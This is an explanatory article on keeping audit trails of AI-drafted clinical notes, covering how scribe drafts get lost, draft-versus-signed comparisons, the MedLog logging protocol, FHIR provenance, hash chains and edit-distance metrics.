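# Keeping the AI Draft and the Clinician's Corrections: Audit Trails for Clinical AI

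## How an AI draft becomes part of the medical record

After every visit, a clinician has to write a note covering what the patient reported, the examination findings, the clinician's conclusions and the next steps. In the past few years, many clinicians have begun using an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. The clinician then reads the draft, edits it and signs it. The health record system keeps the signed version, which is the text the clinician approved and entered in the record. Whether anybody keeps the draft, exactly as the software first showed it, depends mostly on which product the clinic bought and how the text gets from the scribe into the record. Without the draft, nobody can later tell what the software got wrong, what the clinician corrected, or what both missed.

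In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 29% of physicians used voice-based documentation tools such as ambient scribes, up from 20% in April 2025. Adoption is higher when measured by hospital. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports a study that found 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the market-leading record system, had adopted the tools by June 2025. But many doctors at a hospital with a scribe may not use it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) describe a voluntary trial in Melbourne in which 20 of the 63 doctors with access used the tool. Uptake also varies by country. The UK survey *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used a scribe in August 2025, while *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish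 outpatient care* reports use in about 31% of consultations by December 2025.

Other documents go through the same sequence of draft, edit and signature. Language models draft replies to patients' portal messages, using the message and parts of the chart. They draft discharge summaries from the notes, results and orders of a hospital stay, and radiology reports from the radiologist's dictated findings or the image itself. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 19% of physicians used AI to draft portal replies and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

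### One note, from sound to signature

In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor that she has had chest pain for a week when she climbs stairs, but the AI draft of the visit note reads "denies chest pain". The doctor notices the error, changes "denies" to "reports", and signs the note.

An AI-drafted note starts as sound, and Kuhn (2026) describes the steps that follow in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A microphone turns the voices in the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Some products save a recording first, while others process the sound as it arrives. Noteless, the web-based scribe that clinicians tried in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, sends the recording to the cloud and drafts the note there. With this kind of product, any audio that is kept is outside the hospital's record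 system. Some tools never store audio, according to UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*.

Speech recognition software then produces a transcript. When several word sequences could fit the same sound, the software picks one using the sound itself and statistical patterns from earlier data. It also sorts the speech by speaker, and a mistake there can turn the doctor's question into the patient's statement. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on ambient scribes, reports that systems frequently misrecognised or dropped sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which in a consultation can mean yes or no. If the woman had answered a question about chest pain with "mm-hm", the error could have entered here. The vendor or the health system may keep the transcript, like the audio, outside the clinical record, though retention varies by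 product and is sometimes limited by automatic deletion.

In the last automated step, a language model turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about format and, in some products, using earlier chart entries. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that nearly all drafted a note within a minute of the end of a 15-minute visit. The note reads just as smoothly when its content is wrong. Kuhn lists reversals of meaning among the faults of this step and describes a case in which a symptom the patient denied was written up as present.

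Each step uses only the output of the previous step, so a draft can accurately reflect a faulty transcript. A reviewer who checks the draft only against that transcript will pass it as correct. "Source" means whatever the software made the draft from, which for a visit note includes both the audio and the transcript. A reviewer needs the audio to tell whether the woman's "yes" was lost during transcription or when the note was written.

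Then the doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, and the record system locks the note. UTHealth Houston's workflow for clinicians ends here with the words "audit trail preserved". It does not specify whether that trail includes the original AI draft.

### Where the draft disappears

Some AI scribes write directly into the record system. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes tools that place a formatted draft in the health record for the clinician to review, edit and sign. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) report from an Amsterdam hospital that Epic now builds its own scribe into its software. In both cases the record system receives the draft before anyone edits it, so it can store a copy. Data from the University of California, Irvine, show that institutions can keep the draft paired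 with the signed version, but integration alone does not guarantee that they do.

Many scribes are separate from the record system. O'Kane and colleagues note that most of the products in the six-scribe comparison required the clinician to copy and paste the note into the record. Suppose the doctor in the invented visit uses one of these, corrects "denies" in the scribe's own window, and pastes the finished note into the chart. The record system receives one block of text in which the patient reports chest pain. Because it never held the word "denies", no setting or search in the hospital's system can recover it. If the doctor pastes first and corrects afterwards, the draft passes through the record system, but perhaps only as unsaved text on a screen. That draft is also lost unless the system saves a copy before the doctor starts typing.

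The hospital holds the signed note, while the vendor may still hold the audio, the transcript and the draft. The vendor may also see clinicians' edits. Abridge, a large scribe company, told reporters that it monitors these edits once a model is in use, according to HealthDay (2026). In the Melbourne trial, Akhlaghi and colleagues had to combine these records themselves. They got transcripts and drafts for 248 emergency visits from the scribe software, and one researcher extracted the matching signed notes from the hospital record by hand. He could find them because the ethics approval required every AI-assisted note to carry a marker line at its start and end.

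Record systems log a lot of activity, but their logs may not preserve the AI draft. An access log lists who opened or changed what, and when, but contains none of the note's text. For the invented visit, it might show that the doctor opened the note at 10:41 and signed it at 10:42. These times are useful (UTHealth Houston counts metadata showing rapid sign-off among the compliance risks of scribes), but they don't show what the draft said. A version history does contain text, since it stores the successive saved states of a document, but it begins with the first save. If the first saved state already reads "reports chest pain", the version history can be complete and still not include the draft.

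An audit trail records enough to reconstruct how the signed text was written, including the draft and the edits. For this visit, it would have to include the draft sentence with "denies" and the change to "reports".

### Three comparisons

With the source, the draft and the signed version all in hand, a reviewer can set them against one another in pairs.

| Comparison | In the invented visit | What it shows |
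|---|---|---|
| Source against draft | She reported chest pain; the draft has "denies" | The machine's errors |
| Draft against signed version | "Denies" became "reports" | What the clinician changed |
| Source against signed version | She reported chest pain; the signed note has "reports" | What survived (here, nothing) |

Now add a second fault to the visit. The woman also mentioned that her father had a heart attack at 50, the draft left this out, and the doctor did not notice. The draft then has two errors. The doctor made one correction, meaning an edit that repairs a clinical error or omission, and the missing family history is a surviving error, one that was in the draft and is still there after signature. The catch rate, the share of the draft's errors that clinicians correct before signing, is

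catch rate = corrected errors ÷ (corrected errors + surviving errors) = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%.

Nobody can work out that fraction from two of the three texts.

If the hospital has the draft and the signed version but no source, it can see that one word changed but not why. The draft may have been wrong, or the doctor may have misremembered. The woman may also have denied the pain at first and then mentioned it at the door, after the recording had stopped, in which case the draft was accurate and the doctor added new information. Comparing the two texts doesn't reveal the missing family history, because both omit it, so the doctor appears to have caught every error.

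In the Melbourne study, clinicians made 872 additions to the drafts, and the researchers checked each against the transcript. According to their table, 722 of the additions (83%) restored information that was in the transcript the software had worked from but missing from its note. The other 150 added information absent from the transcript. Without the transcripts, the researchers could not have told the two groups apart. The 83% is not an error rate, because the researchers did not judge which omissions were clinical errors. The matching was also automated, and the company that supplied the scribe appears among the authors' affiliations.

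The draft is usually lost, which makes the AI scribe look more accurate than it is. The recording and the signed note both have the woman reporting chest pain, so nothing shows that the draft recorded the opposite. A hospital that audited its scribe this way would find only the error in the family history. It could not tell whether the scribe or the clinician made that error, since a clinician can delete a correct sentence from a draft as easily as fix a wrong one. Comparing the recording with the signed note shows every error in the final note, but the hospital needs the draft to separate the scribe's errors that the clinician missed from those the clinician introduced.

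The medical record holds the signed version of a note, but a vendor does not have that version if its customers paste the draft into another company's system and edit it there. The vendor can count "denies" as an error of its model but cannot find out whether the word reached the chart.

### A precedent from dictation

Researchers made these comparisons before ambient scribes were in use. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two US health care organisations. In this older workflow, a physician dictated the note, software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers had the text from every stage. To create a reference version, a student transcribed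 each recording from scratch, replaying it at different speeds and checking doubtful passages against the patient's chart. Annotators marked every departure from the reference, and two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
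|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

O'Kane and colleagues cite this study as evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures are right, but they are percentages of notes containing such errors, not of errors. The number of significant errors fell further, from 468 to 21, or by about 96%. The transcriptionist accounted for 427 of the net reduction of 447, before the physician saw the text. Physicians received notes containing 41 significant errors and signed notes containing 21, a net reduction of about half. A doctor using an ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist to correct the draft first, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% doesn't show how many errors that doctor will catch alone.

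Several of the errors resemble the one in the invented visit. The software inserted "no" before "distal biliary obstruction", and recorded that a patient agreed with a recommendation when the patient had disagreed. The transcriptionist and the physician both missed some errors, such as when speech recognition dropped "as needed" from a patient's instructions to take oxycodone only as needed for pain. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists leave where they cannot make out a word, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians did edit the notes, making stylistic changes to 71, adding information to 59 and removing it from 37. A simple count of edits would have mixed these changes with the corrections.

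Even with the audio, each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found in a subset of 33 notes they both marked. Errors are easier to identify in dictation, because the physician speaks the words meant to appear in the note and any departure from them is at least a possible error. An ambient scribe is supposed to leave out much of what people say in the room. A recording can help, but deciding whether the scribe was wrong to leave out the father's heart attack takes clinical judgement.

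## What the audit trail should record

Keeping the source, the draft and the signed version makes the three comparisons possible, but those texts alone don't show how the draft was produced or who edited it. Suppose a reviewer finds "denies chest pain" in a draft six months after the visit. To act on it, she has to know which version of the software wrote the words, what instructions it was following, and whether the doctor or an assistant changed them. Those facts are easy to store while the software is drafting the note, but often impossible to recover afterwards.

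For decades, networked machines from different makers have used a standard format called syslog to report events to a central server. *MedLog* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, is an open protocol that does something similar for medical AI, with pilots in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam. The pilots logged intensive care alerts, tetanus monitoring, sepsis reporting and predictions of missed appointments, but not drafted visit notes, so applying MedLog to notes takes some adaptation.

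### The nine fields

MedLog creates a record each time a person or a program uses an AI model. The record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback.

The header holds identifiers, the time and the protocol version, and can record resource use such as computing time. The model field identifies the model that ran. A product name is not enough, because a vendor can replace the model behind a scribe without renaming the scribe.

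The user is the person or program that called the model, and the target is the person the output is about. In the invented visit, the doctor is the user and the woman with chest pain is the target. With a chatbot for patients, the same person could be entered in both fields.

Inputs are what the model received, such as the audio and any earlier chart entries for an AI scribe. Artifacts are intermediate products that the software didn't show to anyone, such as the transcript. Outputs are what the software showed to a human, in this case the draft. Recording the three separately lets a reviewer trace an error to the step that caused it.

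Outcomes are later events in the patient's care or the hospital's systems that somebody attributes to the model's output. Feedback is the user's response to the output.

### One run, several messages

Software does not have to fill in all nine fields at once. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, version 0.0.1, defines the messages that a program sends to the log. There are five types:

- the start of a run, with the model, user, target and inputs
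- an internal artifact
- content shown to a human user
- a later outcome
- explicit feedback from the user

All five are write-once, so a program can add a message but cannot change one later. Each message has its own event_id, a run_id that all messages from the same run share, and a parent_event_id that points to the earlier message it expands on.

Logging each step as it happens leaves a record even if the scribe crashes. Suppose the scribe transcribes the visit and then crashes before it writes the note. The log already has the opening message and the transcript, so a reviewer can see that the scribe started work for this patient but never produced a draft. A program that waited until the end to send one complete record would have sent nothing. The doctor would have typed the note by hand, and the visit would look like one where nobody used the scribe. If crashes are more common in long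 visits or visits with an interpreter, an audit of the surviving drafts would miss that too.

The specification requires an event_id in every message, but it does not require a run_id and it allows an empty parent_event_id. A scribe could therefore meet the specification and still send messages that nobody can link later. If a hospital wants to be able to reconstruct its notes, its contract with the vendor should require a run_id in every message.

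### Where the doctor's text could go

None of the five message types is meant for text that a clinician has edited or signed. The existing types offer three possible places for it, some better than others.

Recording the doctor's edits in a second "content shown to a human" message would be the worst choice, because a reviewer expects that message to contain the machine's words. A feedback message is more plausible, since the tetanus pilot used the feedback field to record behaviour, specifically whether clinicians had handled or ignored an alert. But the specification describes this message as explicit feedback, and a doctor who fixes a word is not necessarily giving any. Mixing edits with ratings and complaints would also make each of them harder to count.

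The outcome message is the best fit for recording the signed note, which is a later result of the AI draft. Outcome messages attribute later results, in the patient or in a system, to an earlier run. The hospital would need to add a label such as "edit" or "signed version" to distinguish these entries from outcomes like a hospital admission. A new message type for human revisions would be cleaner, but other software that follows version 0.0.1 would not recognise it.

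MedLog also allows a program to store a pointer instead of the content itself. This reduces the number of places that hold patient data and lets a hospital keep the log separate from the legal medical record. For drafts, the pointer has to lead to a separate copy that nobody can overwrite. If the log only points to "note 5512" in the record system, then after signing the pointer leads to the signed version, which reads "reports chest pain", and the draft is lost even though the log looks complete.

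The message recording the draft should come from the software that displays it, because the draft is the text as first shown to the doctor. A hospital can adopt MedLog without altering a model by putting a small program between the model and the software that calls it, and copying whatever passes through. But a scribe may reformat the model's answer or drop part of it before the doctor sees it, and that program would miss those changes. If the scribe runs in a vendor's cloud, the hospital cannot intercept the traffic between the vendor's own models, so the vendor has to send those messages.

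### What to add for drafts

For AI-drafted text, the trail needs eight items, some of which MedLog already has room for.

| Item | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered draft | What did the software write before anyone touched it? |
| Prompt or template version | Did a change in the instructions cause the error, and which other notes did those instructions produce? |
| Pointer to the source | Did the doctor correct the draft, or add something the software never received? |
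| Timed edits | Who or what made each change, and in what order? |
| Signed version | What did the next clinician read? |
| Acceptance without change | Did the doctor leave the draft alone, or did the log miss the edits? |
| Reason for the edit (optional) | Did the doctor mean to repair an error, or just prefer another wording? |
| Later amendments | What did somebody add or change after signing? |

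The audit trail should record the versions of the prompt, which gives the language model its instructions, and the template, which sets the layout of the note. Vendors, hospitals and sometimes individual doctors can change them. If one doctor's template enters "denies" for chest pain unless the model finds otherwise, and another doctor's does not, the two would get different error rates even with the same model version. The hospital can store each version of the template once and put only its number in the record of each note.

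The audit trail should record each completed change, with the time and the person or program responsible, but it doesn't need to log every keystroke. Comparing the draft with the signed version shows the net change but not who made each edit or when. An assistant may have tidied the patient's history before the signing doctor opened the note, or the record system may have inserted a new blood result automatically.

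When a doctor signs a draft without changing it, the log should record that the scribe compared the draft with the signed version and found them identical. Without this entry, a reader can't tell whether the doctor changed nothing or the edit log broke, though the entry does not show that the doctor read the draft. The log should also record drafts that the doctor discards, because otherwise the worst drafts could drop out of the statistics.

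Giving a reason for an edit should be optional, because a doctor who has to explain every changed word will soon pick whichever option is quickest to select. Showing a short menu (error in the draft, something missing, new information, style) for a sample of edits would probably give better answers than requiring a reason for every edit. The audit trail should store the version of the menu along with the doctor's choice, because the wording can influence that choice. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a template for recording what people tell the developers of a machine learning system. It starts with who was consulted, why, and how the developers presented the system to them, partly because a leading request can distort the answer. It then links the feedback to each update the developers considered, why they chose it, and its effect. A note's audit trail doesn't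 need all of that, but developers can cite its run_id when an edit leads them to change the software.

A doctor may amend a note because the draft was wrong and nobody noticed at first, or because a test result arrived the next day. The trail should link the amendment to the original run, and a reviewer should decide whether the draft was wrong.

### The chest-pain visit, written out

The record below is for the invented visit, now dated 3 March. Every row also includes the run_id (R-2071), the protocol version and the scribe software's identity. Edits, the signed version and amendments are outcome messages with an added label. The doctor's reason goes in a feedback message because a reason chosen from a menu is explicit feedback.

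| Event and parent | Time | Message type | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (none) | 3 March, 10:39:05 | Start of run | Model 4.2.1; template "Clinic visit", version 17; user: the doctor; target: the patient; input: pointer to the audio |
| E2 (E1) | 10:39:41 | Artifact | Transcript, in which the woman reports a week of chest pain on stairs and her father's heart attack at 50 |
| E3 (E2) | 10:41:06 | Content shown | The full draft, including "Denies chest pain", with no family history |
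| E4 (E3) | 10:41:37 | Outcome: edit | The doctor changes "Denies" to "Reports" |
| E5 (E4) | 10:41:40 | Feedback | Reason: "error in the draft"; menu version 2 |
| E6 (E3) | 10:42:10 | Outcome: signed version | The full signed note, including "Reports chest pain"; identical to draft: no |
| E7 (E6) | 17 March, 09:15:22 | Outcome: amendment | The doctor adds "Father had a heart attack at 50"; reason: omitted from the note |

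A reviewer can see from these records that the transcript (E2) is right about the chest pain and the draft (E3) is wrong, so the error came from the step that wrote the note. The doctor caught it 31 seconds after the draft appeared and signed 33 seconds later. The father's heart attack is in the transcript but in neither the draft nor the signed version, so its omission was a surviving error for two weeks. The amendment came after signing, so it doesn't raise the catch rate.

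If the doctor had signed the draft unchanged, E4 and E5 would be absent and E6 would read "identical to draft: yes". The record contains no assessment of the note, so the reviewer still has to judge it. If she doubts the transcript, she can use the audio that E1 points to.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

Several people could benefit from slightly altering this record. The vendor might want to change the original draft to say "reports", and a doctor who missed something might want to backdate an edit.

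The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. MedLog's write-once messages follow the same rule. If an entry is wrong, someone adds a correction, and both stay in the log. An administrator may still be able to turn the rule off or replace the whole log with an edited copy.

A hash chain makes that kind of change visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function even a one-letter change gives a different one. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

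A toy version is easy to work out by hand. Each letter has a value, from a = 1 to z = 26. To get an entry's fingerprint, we add its letter values to seven times the previous fingerprint and keep the last three digits. The example has three entries, which are the draft's "denies", the doctor's "reports", and the word "signed".

| Entry | Sum of letters | Original chain | Chain after someone rewrites the draft as "reports" |
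|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 56 ("denies") | 56 | 111 |
| Edit | 111 ("reports") | 7 × 56 + 111 = 503 | 7 × 111 + 111 = 888 |
| Signature | 58 ("signed") | 7 × 503 + 58 = 3,579, so 579 | 7 × 888 + 58 = 6,274, so 274 |

If the vendor changes only the word in the first entry, its letters add up to 111 and no longer match the stored fingerprint of 56. If the vendor also replaces the 56 with 111, the second entry stops matching. To hide the change, the vendor must recalculate every later fingerprint too, and the last one becomes 274 instead of 579. Anyone who wrote down 579 beforehand will notice. Without a copy held elsewhere, somebody who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain unnoticed, so the hospital and the vendor should send each other the latest fingerprint every night, or send it to an outside party.

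The toy function is useless in practice because the name "Denise" also gives 56. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Even with a better hash function, a hash chain reveals only changes made after an entry was logged. If a scribe logs the wrong draft, the chain will still be valid. The chain also can't reveal a run that nobody logged. To find those runs, the hospital has to compare the number of AI-assisted notes in the chart with the number of runs in the log.

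If the chain includes the patient's words and the hospital later has to delete them, every check from that point on will fail. The usual solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the hospital can delete the text and the checks will still pass. If the text is very short, somebody could still guess it by calculating the fingerprints of likely words, such as "denies" and "reports", and seeing which one matches. Adding a random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting the string along with the text, prevents this.

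*OMP Clinical AI Profile* (2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme, a three-layer cryptographic design for records of clinical AI and of the people who review it. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard. It covers decisions on medical necessity, clinical decision support, diagnostic assistance and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment), but does not list drafted notes.

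Unlike a private hash chain, a blockchain is copied across several organisations, which follow a common procedure to agree on each new entry, so no single one of them can rewrite it unnoticed. The MedLog proposal lists blockchain as one possible tool for exchanging records between institutions. For a hospital and its scribe vendor, it seems hard to justify. Swapping fingerprints every night already exposes a rewritten log with almost no effort, while a blockchain needs several organisations to maintain it. Personal data on the chain is also very hard to delete from every copy. A blockchain is easier to justify where many hospitals, vendors and a regulator share one log and none of them trusts another to host it. Even then, only fingerprints should go on the chain, and it would be no better than any other log at showing whether the scribe had recorded the right draft.

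### What the existing health data standards can carry

A hospital can record all of this using FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data, maintained by the health data standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or a document. Two types of resource are directly relevant to audit trails.

In FHIR, an AuditEvent is an entry in an access log, so it would record when the doctor opened and signed the note. A Provenance records who or what produced a resource and from which sources. For the note, it could list the scribe as author, the doctor as verifier, and the transcript as one of the sources.

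HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial-use guide that HL7 is still revising, describes how to mark content that AI has produced or changed. Every resource that AI has influenced must carry a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). An optional Provenance resource can identify the AI system, the prompt, the patient data that the system received, the time, the people who oversaw it, and a model card, which is a document describing the model and how its makers trained it. Since many labelled resources will have no Provenance, HL7 warns that systems should not treat a missing one as a sign that no AI was involved.

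The label became compulsory only recently. In an earlier build of the guide, HL7 strongly recommended it but did not enforce it, reasoning that labels could have adverse effects in some uses.

The label is too coarse for auditing drafts. The note in the invented visit would carry AIAST whether the doctor corrected "denies", rewrote the whole page or signed without looking. HL7 acknowledges that the code doesn't indicate how much the AI was involved or whether a clinician reviewed the result. A system can also attach the label to a single element within a resource, which works well for a coded diagnosis. But a visit note is often sent as one attached document, which has no separate element for the word "denies".

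Provenance records come closer to what an audit trail needs. In HL7's sample record *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, the AI's work starts at 12:00 and the system records it at 12:05. Storing both times helps an auditor notice entries written long after the event. The HL7 guide's fullest example lists a human verifier separately from the AI author, but neither role shows what the person changed. A Provenance record also describes the resource it points to, so if it points to the finished note, the draft is still missing.

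The current standard allows a workaround. The hospital can save the draft as a separate document, and the signed note's Provenance can list it under FHIR's "revision" role as the earlier version that the doctor revised. The timestamped edits and the doctor's reasons would still fit better in a MedLog-style log. It would be sensible to send the label and a short Provenance with the note to other hospitals, and to keep the draft and the edits in a local log that uses the same identifiers.

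### The cost of keeping everything

MedLog's designers expect their logs to take up gigabytes to terabytes a day in each hospital. For scribes, nearly all of that would be audio. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 scribed visits a day, each 15 minutes long. At 150 words a minute, each transcript has about 2,250 words, and the draft and signed version might add 500 words each. At six bytes a word, the text takes about 20 kilobytes a visit, or 40 megabytes a day. Uncompressed speech at a common quality (16,000 measurements a second, two bytes each) takes about 29 megabytes a visit, or 58 gigabytes a day, nearly 1,500 times as much. Compression would shrink the audio, but it would still take up more space than the text. Storage alone therefore gives hospitals little reason to discard any drafts, but they do need to decide whether to keep the audio.

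Besides paying for storage, the hospital has to encrypt, back up and index the log, control who can open it, and pay people to review it. Logging could also slow the scribe down, so the software should send log messages in the background. However, the scribe has to copy each draft before the doctor can start typing in it. A clinic with an unreliable connection can hold the messages on the device and send them later.

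Keeping smaller records is one way to cut costs. For places with few resources, MedLog allows a minimal record containing only the header, the model and the outputs. This preserves the draft, which is already better than most current practice. But it omits the source and the signed version, so nobody could calculate a catch rate from it.

Another option is to keep full detail only when it is most likely to be useful. MedLog suggests keeping complete traces during a pilot and after a major update, and after that only for a sample of runs or for runs flagged as risky by a rule. HL7 similarly warned in the earlier build of its guide that recording the whole process is very verbose and may not be justified beyond a model's initial use. For a scribe, a new template should count as an update, since it can introduce errors even when the model hasn't changed.

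Flagging risky runs fills the sample with cases that somebody already thought unusual, so slow changes in ordinary cases go unseen. With scribes, keeping the audio only for notes that doctors edited heavily would discard the recordings that could reveal errors caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who has begun to show this bias will make few edits and leave many errors in her notes.

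A better plan is to keep the audio for all flagged visits and a random sample of the others, and to record each visit's chance of selection. Suppose a rule flags 100 of 1,000 visits, and the hospital keeps the audio for all of those plus 90 of the other 900. Reviewers find errors in 20 of the flagged notes and 9 of the others. The raw error rate, 29 out of 190 or about 15%, is too high because flagged visits are over-represented. Each unflagged visit had a one in ten chance of selection, so its result should count ten times. That gives an estimated 20 + 9 × 10 = 110 notes with errors out of 1,000, or 11%. Nobody can make this correction later if the log doesn't store the chances of selection.

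Parts of the record can also be kept for different lengths of time. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs* (2018) ties audit data to the life of the medical record, so the compact entries may have to last for many years, while the bulky audio could be deleted much sooner. It helps to keep all the audio for a few weeks before deleting any. In the invented visit, the amendment about the father's heart attack arrived after 14 days. If the hospital still has the recording then, it can add the visit to the group it keeps.

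## Comparing the draft with the signed version

If a hospital keeps both texts, software can list every difference between them. The software first matches each word in the draft with its counterpart in the signed version. Programmers have long used diff programs to compare two versions of a file this way, and these programs work on clinical notes too.

### Lining up the two texts

The Myers diff algorithm finds the smallest set of insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. For notes, it usually compares whole words. Suppose the draft reads "Patient denies chest pain on stairs" and the signed version reads "Patient reports chest pain when climbing stairs". Both contain "patient", "chest", "pain" and "stairs" in the same order, so the program keeps those four words. It deletes "denies" and "on" and inserts "reports", "when" and "climbing". These five operations are the fewest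 that can turn the draft into the signed version.

The algorithm finds this list by searching for a path through a grid, with the draft's words along the top and the signed version's words down the side. A step to the right deletes a word of the draft, and a step down inserts a word of the signed version. Where two words match, a diagonal step keeps the word and doesn't count as an edit. Every path from the top left corner to the bottom right is one way of turning the draft into the signed version, and the best path has the fewest edits. The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and so on until it reaches the bottom right corner, which takes five edits in this example. At each stage it keeps only the furthest point on each diagonal, so it doesn't have to try every path.

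Most diff programs then pair a deletion with the insertion next to it and display them as a replacement, so a reviewer sees that "denies" became "reports". But the algorithm compares only the two texts and has no record of what the doctor typed. If she rewrote a whole paragraph, it may match a "the" or "with" that two unrelated sentences share and break one rewritten sentence into many small edits.

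The edits a comparison finds also depend on how the software prepares the text. If it treats "pain" and "pain." as different words, a doctor who turns a paragraph into bullet points will appear to have made dozens of edits. If it strips out all punctuation, a correction from "1.5 mg" to "15 mg" goes undetected.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a word-level Myers diff on 314 note sections from the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* The diff produced 1,804 operations: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. The researchers then expanded each operation to the full sentence or sentences around it and merged any that touched or overlapped, which left 713 "edit units". Readers need this context to judge an edit, such as a change from "denies" to "reports" before the words "chest pain".

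### Scoring the difference

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It counts a substitution as one operation, where the Myers algorithm counts a deletion and an insertion. In the example, the distance is three words: "reports" for "denies", "when" for "on", and the added "climbing". To compare notes of different lengths, we divide by the length of the longer text:

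percentage edited = Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text = 3 ÷ 7 = 43%.

The score can't go above 100%, because in the worst case the program substitutes every word of the shorter text and inserts the rest.

The same formula works with characters instead of words, but gives different results. Two hospitals that both report a "percentage edited" should check that they are counting the same unit.

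*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used the character version as its main outcome. For each of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, the study compared two accounts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The patient's own physicians wrote one, and a language model inside the Epic record system drafted the other. Ten resident doctors, who did not know which was which, read the chart for 10 minutes and then had three minutes to improve each text towards a written quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

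Small and colleagues concluded that the AI drafts came closer to the standard, but some of the gap probably comes from text length. The AI texts averaged 282 words and the physicians' texts 226, so the same number of changes gives a lower percentage for the AI. The residents changed 617 characters in the average AI text and 782 in the average physician text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three-minute limit also restricted how much the residents could change.

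Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They rated the AI texts, which had needed less editing, as more complete but slightly worse for confabulations (invented or erroneous statements). They preferred the physician-written text on confabulations in 52 of 200 ratings and the AI text in 19, and saw no difference in 129. Most of those 52 preferences were slight.

### One word against forty

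Suppose the note from the invented chest-pain visit is 200 words long, and the doctor changes only "denies" to "reports". She has edited 0.5% of the words (1 ÷ 200) and reversed the note's meaning about the patient's main symptom.

A colleague gets a 200-word draft with no errors. He dislikes its style and replaces 40 words, or 20% of the draft, with synonyms such as "physician" for "doctor" and "stated" for "said". His harmless rewording scores forty times as high as her correction, so a hospital that reviews its most heavily edited notes first would review his note before hers.

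The number of characters changed doesn't show how much a correction matters clinically. A doctor who corrects "50 mg" to "500 mg" adds one character to a note of perhaps 1,200, but raises the dose tenfold.

The score can also mislead a hospital that tracks it over time. Suppose a doctor corrects one wrong word in every 200-word draft and rewords another 40, so she edits 20.5% of each draft. The vendor then adjusts the template to her taste and she stops rewording. Her score drops to 0.5%, which looks like a large improvement, but the software is making as many errors as before. If she then stops checking the drafts, the score will improve again, to 0%.

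Physicians make many edits that have little effect on the medical content. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system called g-AMIE took histories from patient actors and drafted notes for primary care physicians to review. The physicians often edited the notes, in many cases to shorten them or to remove the justification for the possible diagnoses. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses and management plans. Shorter notes may still be easier to read, which those measures would not capture. But the number of edits alone would have suggested that the drafts needed a lot of correction.

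The amount of editing is therefore a rough guide to how much work the clinician put into the text, but not to the clinical importance of the changes. A sudden jump after a software update is worth investigating, as is a long run of drafts signed without edits. Some unedited drafts are to be expected, because many need no important correction. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of the AI-generated notes in its pilot were free from significant errors.

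### Adding and cutting

A doctor who trims a rambling draft and a doctor who fills in a thin one can edit the same percentage of the text. Reporting additions and deletions separately is useful because they point to different faults in the software.

In the Melbourne emergency department, Akhlaghi and colleagues found that doctors added about eight times as many words to the drafts as they deleted (18,140 versus 2,274 across 248 presentations). In the median note they added 50 words and deleted none. They most often revised the history of the presenting complaint (266 of 1,143 revisions) and the management plan (262).

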